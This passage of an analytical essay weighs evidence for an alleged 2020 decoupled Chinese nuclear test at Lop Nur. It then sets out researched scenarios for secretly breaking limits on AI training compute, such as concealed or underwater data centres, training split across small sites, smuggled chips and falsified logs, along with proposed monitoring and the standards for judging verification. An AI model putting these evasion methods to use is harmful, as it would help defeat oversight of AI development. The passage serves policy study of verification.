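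NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation, found the 09:18 signal independently and, by Osugi's account, estimated a yield of 3 to 15 tons. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which favours an explosion. An explosion pushes outward and produces mainly compressional waves, while rock sliding along a fault in an earthquake produces more shear waves. But Liang reports NORSAR's caution that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station recorded them. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

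The location is uncertain for the same reason. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are more than 100 km from the test site, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) points out. They are also about 60 km from each other. With only one useful station, the errors could be large enough that both events were at the test site, or at the same spot. Still, *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from SWP, a research institute that advises the German government, goes too far in treating an epicentre beneath the test site as established.

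In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington compared commercial satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change but called the result inconclusive, because China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in a tunnel without disturbing the surface.

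In any case, their pictures could have missed the digging, which would have been the most visible part of the work. By the National Academies' figures, a cavity for a fully decoupled explosion of 0.3 kt in granite would produce roughly 50,000 tonnes of broken rock. The digging would have happened well before the test, and perhaps before March. Older images that could show rock piles growing would be a better check than a pair taken around the test date.

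Later images do show work at Lop Nur. Richard Stone's February 2026 article in *Science*, *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, describes three new tunnels and drilling rigs 30 m tall. Renny Babiarz, who analyses satellite images, told him that two recently dug shafts were "most likely" for nuclear tests with a yield. This supports DiNanno's claim about preparations more than his claim about 2020. SWP notes that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian test sites.

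### From magnitude to yield

The accusation has two parts, that the event was a nuclear explosion and that a cavity muffled it. If both are true, one can try to work out the yield. Seismologists fitted the following formula to larger explosions at the main Soviet test site, with m for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y.

For a tamped explosion of magnitude 2.75, log Y is (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about −2.27. The yield is therefore about 5 tons, which is within NORSAR's range. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, also gives about 5 tons, while SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department.

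A cavity with a decoupling factor of 20 would have lowered the magnitude by log 20, or 1.3 units, so the same device would have registered 4.05 if tamped, which corresponds to about 0.3 kt under the formula. The table repeats the calculation for other factors. Its last column uses a common shortcut, multiplying the 5-ton yield by the decoupling factor, which is correct only if amplitude is proportional to yield.

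| Assumed decoupling factor | Yield, factor applied to amplitude | Yield, factor applied to yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tamped) | 5 tons | 5 tons |
| 5 | 50 tons | 30 tons |
| 10 | 120 tons | 50 tons |
| 20 | 0.3 kt | 110 tons |
| 40 | 0.7 kt | 220 tons |
| 70 | 1.6 kt | 380 tons |

The bottom row probably does not apply to Lop Nur, because the factor of 70 comes from salt. The National Academies found no salt there thick enough for a decoupling cavity, and Liang notes that China's past tests were in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez call the site geologically suited to decoupling because it is "built into a salt lake", but a salt lake is not a deep salt deposit. The Academies give a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock. Kitov gives 5 to 10 for long cavities similar to tunnels, based on chemical explosions. A tunnel would be the easiest space to use at a site that already has tunnels,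 and Kitov's factors would lower the estimated yield to between 30 and 120 tons.

All these yields extrapolate the formula to explosions far smaller than those it was based on, so a small error in its slope would change them greatly. If the true slope were 1 instead of 0.75, and the formula were right at 10 kt, a tamped explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of about 35 tons instead of 5. The formula also describes different rock at a different site, and uses magnitudes averaged over many stations. An error of 0.3 in a magnitude from a single station would change the yield by a factor of 2.5.

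The National Academies' table of detectable yields offers a rough check, because it covers small explosions and treats amplitude as proportional to yield. A tamped explosion of magnitude 2.75 would have a yield of about 20 tons according to the table, four times the result from the Soviet formula. The corresponding yield for a cavity in hard rock is 0.4 to 0.8 kt, close to the middle column above. The agreement is partly coincidental, since the higher starting yield offsets the smaller increase from the decoupling factor. A few hundred tons is therefore a reasonable estimate of the yield if there was a nuclear explosion in a spherical cavity in granite.

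### Reasoning from an assumed cavity

Philipp Rombach's calculation for SWP shows how easily that condition gets lost. He starts with 10 tons, multiplies by 20 to 40 and arrives at a yield of "at least" 200 to 400 tons. He then argues that such a yield "strongly suggests" a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But he gets 200 to 400 tons only by assuming a decoupled nuclear test. A few tons of tamped explosive could have produced the signal the station recorded, and multiplying the estimate adds no evidence of a larger explosion.

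An assumed decoupling factor can make one weak signal fit almost any yield. In the table, the same magnitude is compatible with anything from 5 tons to 1.6 kt. An earthquake or a chemical explosion could also produce it. If the signal had been ten times weaker, an accuser could still have proposed a test of a few hundred tons in a better cavity. An event of magnitude 2.75 is therefore consistent with a decoupled test but is only weak evidence of one.

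The assumed factor also determines how serious the alleged violation looks. The National Academies, as Liang summarises them, thought that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 tons and 1 kt could improve or prove more advanced designs. Rombach uses the 200 to 400 tons to argue that a safety test is less plausible than a weapon design test. A safety test checks that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if part of its chemical explosive goes off by accident, so its yield should be close to zero. But Rodgers and Bermudez note that an American safety test in 1957, Coulomb-C, unexpectedly yielded 500 tons.

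Rombach has one argument that does not depend on the yield. He reads the second event, 12 seconds after the first, as the collapse of the cavity, and says that such a pair fits neither natural earthquakes nor typical mine blasts. According to Stone's article, however, closely spaced jolts can also "simply" be earthquakes. A collapse would also be some evidence against a large decoupling factor, because a cavity wall that fell in within seconds may well have been overloaded. A confirmed collapse would be good evidence of an underground explosion but poor evidence of decoupling, since tamped explosions also leave cavities that collapse, as Rainier's did.

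The alternative explanations have weaknesses too. Kitov searched the monitoring data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which compares new signals with recordings of earlier events nearby. He knew only the date of the alleged test, not the time. In an area of roughly 750 by 780 km he found 30 small events that the standard method had mostly missed, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggested to him that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. The alleged test, at 09:18, falls within those hours. But the busiest spots were near two corners of the area, a few hundred kilometres from the CTBTO's coordinates, and analysts had not yet checked the automatically assembled events. An ordinary blast is possible, though nobody has matched the 09:18 signals to a particular mine.

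### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told Stone that the public information about the signal did not establish that its source was an explosion, that it was nuclear or that it was at the test site. Each of those claims would need different evidence.

To show that there was an explosion, seismologists would want recordings from more stations, preferably closer ones, to fix the location and check whether the compressional waves were strong in every direction. Comparing the waveforms with those of past events can also help. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) studied a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site and found that its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than like those of China's nuclear tests. However, the 2022 event's signal was about a hundred times stronger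 than that of the 2020 event, and far more stations recorded it.

Paul Richards, the Columbia University geophysicist who wrote with Zavales on the early test-ban talks, told Stone that China already has the data. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers, mostly closed to outsiders, and its records could show whether the event was an earthquake or a mine blast. Rombach argues that if Beijing does not respond openly, there will be "strong grounds" for concluding that it carried out a secret test. Refusing to release helpful records would be somewhat suspicious, but China already kept most of this network closed, so its silence about one day in 2020 is weak evidence of a test.

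Even good seismic records might not show whether there was a cavity. A decoupled explosion should keep its strength up to a higher frequency than a tamped one with the same low-frequency signal. Scaling the National Research Council's 10 kt example by the cube root of the yield puts this limit, the corner frequency, at about 25 hertz for a tamped explosion of 5 tons and about 40 hertz for a decoupled one of 300 tons. Regional stations often record only up to about 20 hertz, so the two might look alike at Makanchi. Instruments much closer to the source would have a better chance of telling them apart.

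Radioactive gas or particles would be the most direct sign that an explosion was nuclear. The US Air Force flies aircraft that sample the air for them, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced a detection. The lack of one does not rule out a Chinese test, because a well-contained test might release nothing. Any radioactive xenon from June 2020 has long since decayed, so investigators today would have to look for longer-lived traces underground.

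Intelligence could also provide evidence of a cavity where seismology cannot. Stone's examples are intercepted conversations among Chinese weapons scientists and images of a steel containment vessel before its installation. He and Weitz both count such vessels as a form of decoupling. American officials have not described the chamber, so the public does not know what kind China is supposed to have used. United24 Media relays a *Washington Post* report of 9 March that US intelligence agencies believe China carried out a series of very-low-yield tests in recent years. If the report is right, the government's confidence may rest on more than the seismic data from Makanchi. Outsiders have not seen any such evidence, and they have no good reason to assume either that it is decisive or that it does not exist.

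The CTBT contains procedures for such a dispute, but they do not apply until the treaty enters into force, which still requires nine ratifications, including those of China and the United States. Governments could then ask China for clarification or request an on-site inspection. The treaty leaves the final judgement about an event to governments, not to the CTBTO's scientists. Inspectors could look for a hidden cavity by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface, or by sending seismic waves through the ground. The CTBTO planned to try such instruments in an exercise in Namibia in 2026.

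Osugi suggests that advance notice of large chemical explosions, another measure in the treaty, might have prevented the suspicion. That seems unlikely here, because the measure covers explosions above 300 tonnes, and a chemical blast that produced the Makanchi signal could have been as small as a few tons.

### Talks, and an explosion in Nevada

The accusation added to the pressure for American tests. On 24 March DiNanno told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that officials were still working out how to implement Trump's order, but that any tests would be underground. Weitz quotes him as saying that abstaining while China and Russia tested in secret "creates intolerable disadvantage to the United States". In 1999, when the secret tests were still hypothetical, Paul Robinson had used nearly the same words against the treaty.

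Other proposals sought more information. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called for technical talks with China and Russia on voluntary measures to detect and deter very small tests. Rodgers and Bermudez suggested reciprocal visits to the Chinese, Russian and American test sites, and Weitz suggested that China invite an international team to the location of the 2020 events. Choosing where to send the team would be difficult because the two published locations are 60 km apart. China and Russia also declined an earlier invitation from the Biden administration to send observers to Nevada, according to Rombach.

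Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (25 September 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Trump administration had been quietly talking to China about its growing arsenal, amid doubts about whether China was keeping to the test ban.

Five days later the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons programme, set off chemical explosives in the P Tunnel at its Nevada site. The NNSA (2026) said the experiment focused especially on detecting decoupled explosions. It described these as the type of test that the United States had "determined" China conducted at Lop Nur in June 2020. In less than eight months, an accusation that the CTBTO and NORSAR could not confirm had become part of the official reason for an experiment.

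The experiment was worthwhile whether or not the accusation is true. Scientists recorded the explosion with seismometers, accelerometers and sensors for low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals. They also added radioactive tracers to the explosion and sampled for them, which could help show how gas escapes from a tunnel. The NNSA plans to use the data to check its models and improve its detection software. It did not announce the charge size, the chamber size or a decoupling factor.

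As with Project Cowboy, a chemical explosion can only partly stand in for a nuclear one. The rock in Nevada may also behave differently from the rock at Lop Nur. Better models could still narrow the range of plausible decoupling factors for tunnels. Before applying these models to the signal of 22 June 2020, analysts would have to establish that it came from an explosion in a cavity.

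## Evasion scenarios raised against limits on AI training compute, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 researchers have described several ways a government or company might secretly break a limit on AI training. These scenarios are hypothetical because no treaty limits large training runs or requires countries to declare them. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported, but the two countries have not agreed to any limit on training.

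### What a treaty would monitor

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, computer chips process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the billions of numbers (parameters) that determine how the model behaves. Large runs need thousands of specialised AI chips, which companies house in data centres with heavy-duty power and cooling. Researchers measure the size of these sites in H100-equivalents, after a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

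Some laws already base requirements for AI developers on training compute. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law that imposes reporting requirements on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶.

Draft treaties go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and having governments register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. Scher and Rahman both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the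 development of more powerful AI. Unlike Teller in 1959, they support the kind of treaty whose weaknesses they are looking for.

Monitors would have to check that declared chips do only what their owners report and that nobody is using large numbers of undeclared chips, two tasks that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats separately. The first task requires access to the data centre. For the second, governments can use satellites, informants, customs records and bank data even if the suspected country refuses to cooperate (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024).

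### An undeclared data centre

To train a forbidden model at a secret site, a country would have to acquire the chips without leaving a trail, build and power the site, get rid of its heat and keep its staff quiet until the training ended. How hard this is depends on the size of the site. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions, except for the power of the largest site, which comes from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The times assume the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed.

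| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12 m container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 80 years |

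A data centre with fewer than about 10,000 chips starts to look like any other commercial building. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a data-centre recognition program that found every site above 10 megawatts (MW) in its sample but missed all four below that level. This was an actual test, but it was small and did not involve deliberate concealment.

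Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a country tried to hide its data centres, monitors could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the largest sites would be difficult to conceal. Rahman writes that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because it needs too much space and power. Neither paper bases its claim on an actual attempt.

Cooling is hard to disguise because a data centre has to shed heat for as long as it runs. A month-long run on 100,000 H100s releases nearly as much energy as an 80 kt explosion. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an evader might build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

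*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) calculated whether a country could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Power and cooling looked manageable. In a current faster than about 0.17 m per second, the surface water would warm by no more than 0.3 °C, too little for satellites to distinguish from natural variation. Underwater microphones would need to be within 5 to 20 km to detect the data center, usually inside the suspected country's territorial waters.

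Maintenance was the main obstacle. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Technicians can replace a faulty part in a building on land, but not in a sealed capsule on the seabed. The scale would also be new, since the hypothetical site would need at least 600 times the 240 kilowatts that Microsoft's Project Natick drew during its two years on the seabed off Orkney.

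As with a cavity, building the site would be easier to spot than operating it. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable, and satellites can track them. Teague and colleagues conclude that an evader would do better with a mine or an ordinary industrial building. That seems likely, but they did not calculate the heat or power supply of those alternatives in the same detail.

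### A run spread over many small sites

A developer could divide the chips among many small sites instead of hiding one large one. Chips in a data centre exchange results over connections thousands of times faster than a household internet connection. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces the need for such fast connections by having each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes.

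Rahman simulated an evader who keeps every site below the 16-H100 limit, links the sites through ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second and takes up to two years. The last column of the table gives the compute that an efficient run at a single site would need to produce an equally good model.

| Target (operations) | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
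| 10²⁴ | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | about 75,000 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The result for 10²⁴ operations is a serious problem for the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, because two small sites could break its limit. The result also requires little extrapolation, since Covenant-72B, the largest published model trained with DiLoCo methods, took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half as many.

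The run of 10²⁶ operations is about 200 times larger than the one that trained Covenant-72B. Rahman estimated the efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, and acknowledges that the figures are uncertain at the upper end. The extrapolation is still far smaller than Latter's in 1960, from less than a ton of TNT to 20 kt. But even on Rahman's figures, spreading out the chips would greatly slow the evader. At the speed assumed earlier, the same 75,000 chips in one data centre could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. Spread over thousands of sites, they might need two years to produce a model no better than one from an efficient run a fifth the size. Rahman also assumes that the evader has enough fresh training data, which may be optimistic at this scale.

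Each additional site also increases the risk of discovery. If every site had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of exposure, the chance of all sites escaping notice would be 97 per cent with 34 sites and less than 1 per cent with 4,706. Finding one site might not prove a violation, since inspectors would still have to show that it belonged to a larger run.

Monitoring internet traffic would probably not help much. The traffic would be encrypted, and each site in the 10²⁵ scenario could operate with less bandwidth than an average American household has. Rahman has more confidence in chip registers, whistleblowers and a limit on memory at unregistered sites, since a site with little memory can train only a small model. *The Closing Window* (2026) also considers a memory limit, and warns that lowering the permitted size of unmonitored sites would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

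A developer could also rent chips from several cloud companies so that each company sees only a small job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND model in which a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations is split into 58 runs of 10²². That calculation divides up the operations but does not show that the pieces would combine into one good AI model. The same paper discusses Mueller, a critic who holds that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that nobody could govern it without controlling computing everywhere. Rahman's results support Mueller's view much better for runs near 10²⁴ operations than for runs near 10²⁶.

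### Chips missing from the inventory

A secret data centre and a scattered training run both require chips that monitors do not know about. Evidence from American export controls suggests that large numbers of chips can disappear from official records.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alleged the diversion of nearly 300,000, though many of these allegations have not been proven in court. In one case, a cloud provider had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's records of the provider's sites accounted for only about 86,000. To estimate a total from the allegations, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling investigators detect. It assumed between 10 and 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax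 evasion and corporate fraud.

Even the low estimate is almost four times the number of chips in Rahman's largest scenario. But smuggling past export controls differs from hiding chips from a treaty inventory. Selling the chips is legal within China, so dealers advertised them and talked to reporters. If China were enforcing a treaty, smugglers would have to hide from the Chinese authorities as well. A government that wanted to cheat, however, could protect the smugglers and write the inventory itself.

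Public records also leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may know more, and nothing suggests that the missing chips are all in one place.

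New chips would be easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Monitors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered site. The main difficulty would be chips sold before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues accept that it would be a significant challenge to assure each country that the others were not running a secret project on undeclared chips.

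### Forbidden training inside a declared site

A country could also declare its data centres and lie about what they do. The chips that run a finished model for customers can usually train a new one. To pass off training as permitted work, the evader would have to fake the site's logs, disguise its network traffic and power use, and make sure none of the engineers talked.

MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study lists several checks. Data centres could log their activity for later audits, inspectors could repeat a sample of the work on trusted machines, and sensors could monitor power use and network traffic for the patterns that training produces. But MIRI warns that indirect signs such as power use are hard to rely on when someone is trying to fake them.

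Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes using devices on the network cables to copy all traffic between chips. The owner would keep the data but give the monitor a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, which would reveal any later change. The monitor would then choose records at random, and a secure computer would repeat the recorded work and report only whether that work broke the rules.

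Sampling works well if the records are complete. If a fraction f of them contains forbidden work and the monitor checks n at random, the chance of missing all of it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 6 per cent and n = 50, that is about 4.5 per cent. The calculation assumes that the devices record all traffic and that the secure computer detects any forbidden work in the sampled records, so an evader would try to make one of these assumptions false.

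Even a small error in accounting for compute could leave room for a large training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log how they use their compute. It argues that a basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of total compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could hide the work of 60,000. At the speed assumed earlier, those 60,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

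Claims that this kind of evasion would work are largely conjecture, as are claims that monitors could stop it. Baker and colleagues note that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies involved.

### What monitors could use now

The studies disagree about how soon monitors could check the work of declared data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that nobody can verify rules on data-centre computations today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. They would need to install special monitoring devices and build a data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. The paper's pessimistic assumptions include that scattered training loses almost no efficiency and that the rules cover even secret military uses of AI.

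Cankaya thinks the necessary equipment could in principle be built from parts already on sale, and wants a system that takes weeks or months to deploy. Baker and colleagues agree that some network devices could be added to existing chips, but say the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware around them. They expect evaders to be able to defeat both these devices and security features inside the chips until research has advanced substantially. Cankaya would rely on guards, cameras and random inspections rather than wait for tamper-proof chips. His paper, a working draft that invites experts to find its mistakes, describes a possible design rather than a working system.

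Scher and colleagues fall between these positions. They think engineers could retrofit existing hardware in one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips, but they expect some other hardware mechanisms to take two to five more years.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic still. They consider existing proposals technically sufficient for sites that monitors already know about, mainly because inspectors could shut a site down if they were unsure what it was doing. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies are about different rules. With today's tools, inspectors could count chips and confirm that they were switched off. It is much harder to confirm that working chips are serving customers and not training a forbidden model, and most of the proposed new equipment is for that task. A complete halt would therefore be easier to monitor at declared sites than a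 limit on training, although governments would have to give up far more to accept one.

Interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work need no new chips. Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available methods but cannot say how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

### When a permitted run is enough

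Better algorithms could defeat a treaty's purpose without anyone breaking it, because a training run below the compute limit could then produce a model as capable as those the limit was meant to prevent. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) also separates this problem from hidden and scattered training, since better detection would do nothing to solve it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how quickly models have improved. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. A model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. The scale makes no assumption about training compute, so researchers can use it to compare how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same level. It does not capture all the differences between models' skills. Claude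 models, for example, did better on a coding test than the scale predicted and worse on a test involving images.

Ho and colleagues estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months. Rahman uses an older estimate of threefold a year, at which the same fall takes about two years. A treaty that restricted research might slow this progress. Rahman assumes that efficiency would then improve by 50 per cent a year, and a tenfold fall would take between five and six years.

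New evidence from Anthropic suggests that the problem has already arrived. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan was describing only most of the models, so the most capable ones could still have used more.

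Kaplan's disclosure also makes a hidden data centre more worrying. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a country might be able to conceal one that size. The evader would still need algorithms and data as good as Anthropic's, and would have little compute left for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Governments could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but each reduction would extend it to smaller and less visible sites. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends updating the threshold regularly and using it only to select models for closer examination. This suits a regulator who can order tests of a model, though a low threshold would soon cover many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations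 by the end of 2028. Regular updates suit a treaty less well, because rival governments would have to renegotiate the number every year or two.

Another option is to restrict the research that produces better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including some for finding covert projects. But an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, because researchers can carry it in their heads.

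Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so algorithmic progress would not make a loss limit outdated in the way it would a compute limit. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but identified drawbacks. Loss does not measure what a model learns in the later stage of training, when developers teach it to solve science problems and write code. Monitors also cannot estimate loss from satellite images or electricity use, so they would need access to the model.

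## How much weight an unproven evasion scenario should carry

Nobody has shown that a government could secretly break a limit on training compute, just as nobody in 1959 had shown that a cavity would hide a nuclear test. Governments still have to decide how much such possibilities should count against an agreement, and American officials have applied very different standards.

The strictest standard is to reject any agreement that somebody could conceivably evade, but no agreement would meet it. Harack and colleagues write that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and they imagine a system that flawlessly monitors 80 per cent of a country's computing hardware. Whether the unmonitored 20 per cent matters depends on the agreement's purpose, which engineers can't decide.

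The usual alternative is to ask whether monitors would detect significant cheating in time for other countries to respond. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a study for Congress, traces this standard through the American-Soviet missile talks. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations early enough to offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this was too lax and that the United States would suffer politically if the Soviet Union seemed to violate a treaty at will, even in ways that made no military difference. Its new standard, "effective" verification, covered those violations too.

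Woolf found that the two standards looked much alike in practice once an administration wanted a treaty approved. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran arms control negotiator, defended the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by telling the Senate that it gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviets could not keep a useful force of the missiles undetected. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that a new treaty with Russia on strategic warheads needed no detailed verification because neither side had any interest in evading it. American officials, who had once imagined elaborate ways for the Soviets to hide missiles, stopped worrying mainly because relations with Moscow had improved.

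People who wanted a stricter standard had serious arguments. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* maintained that treaties had not deterred Soviet violations and that these violations had often mattered militarily, citing the SS-25 missile. A 2009 article in *The Foreign Service Journal* warned that a government may neglect its other defences if it wrongly believes a treaty has removed a threat, and that weak monitoring can tempt a country to cheat. These are good reasons to insist on strong monitoring, but a demand for certainty would also have ruled out the missile treaty that Nitze was defending.

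### The same uncertainty, accepted and then rejected

The 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kt shows how much the standard for verification could change without any change in the instruments. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe the dispute from the perspective of test-ban supporters. American seismologists could estimate the yield of a Soviet test to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of their estimates for a 150 kt test would fall between 75 and 300 kt. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought this was good enough because repeated tests above the limit would be detected and a single undetected one would gain the Soviets little.

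In the 1980s the Reagan administration treated the same factor of two as a serious defect. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kt might really have yielded 300 kt, and described what the Soviets could gain from explosions that large. A country that cheats cannot choose the direction of the error, however. A 300 kt test had about 1 chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kt or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 kt or more. If the errors were random, there was only about 1 chance in 1,600 that two such tests would both appear legal.

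A systematic error is different because it repeats in every measurement. There was one in this case. In 1977 the Air Force's reviewers recommended a correction for the stronger signals from the main Soviet test site, but the correction was only about half as large as the data suggested, so some legal tests looked like violations.

Throughout the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Asked in 1988 to explain the charge, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that the United States aimed to verify compliance "beyond reasonable doubt" but could not yet do so, and that this was why "it is likely the Soviets are violating the treaty". He was treating the lack of proof of Soviet compliance as evidence of a violation. Van der Vink and Paine report that a series of reviews had found no technical basis for the accusation.

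Even an honest statement of uncertainty can mislead. The Office of Technology Assessment compared two monitoring methods, a more accurate one with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 and another with a factor of 2. For a test measured at 150 kt, the more accurate method gives a range of 115 to 195 kt at 95 per cent confidence. The other gives almost the same range, 118 to 191 kt, when the confidence level is lowered to 50 per cent. An official can therefore make a method look much better or worse by choosing the confidence level.

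### Adequacy as a political judgement

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, asked why governments had agreed on how to verify some treaties but not others. She concluded that they agree when the key players at home and abroad want an accord and think workable verification will not burden them too much. Better instruments alone do not produce agreement.

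Gallagher separates two sources of difficulty in verification. The first is that countries with no effective authority above them have to judge each other's behaviour for themselves. That would be hard even if everyone negotiated in good faith, and the superpowers made it harder with adversarial methods that increased the pressure to cheat or spy. The second is that people use arguments about verification to get the security policy they already wanted. Those who oppose significant arms control can exploit the real difficulties to block it.

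The 1974 test limit fits her account well, since two administrations accepted the measurement error and a later one that wanted to keep testing objected to it. Scientists at Livermore, where a test ban had little support, also accepted that instruments could not settle the matter. Their paper *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban* concluded that even extensive networks inside a country could not guarantee that every explosion would be identified, and that each nation would have to make a political and military judgement about how much risk to accept.

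But a government can't use her argument to decide which doubts to ignore. Bethe wanted a test ban and still accepted the theory of the big hole because he found the physics persuasive. If supporters of a treaty dismiss every evasion scenario as a political manoeuvre, they will sometimes dismiss a real one. Measurements also limit what a reasonable person can believe. Before Sterling, an official could defend planning for a decoupling factor of either 10 or 300, but afterwards neither was a sensible assumption for a well-made cavity in salt.

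### Questions to ask of any scenario

Governments cannot avoid making a judgement, but they can make it in the open, by putting the same questions to every scenario:

- Has anyone shown that it works, under conditions like those a cheat would face?
- At what scale did they show it, and how far is that from the scale that matters?
- How many separate steps have to succeed?
- What would the cheat gain?
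- What might expose the cheating, apart from the signal the method is meant to hide?
- How large would the same danger be without an agreement?

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress to weigh a treaty's total effect on national security against the alternative of having no treaty. That comparison is easy to forget in an argument about loopholes. Without a ban, a country that might otherwise hide a small test could test openly at much higher yields.

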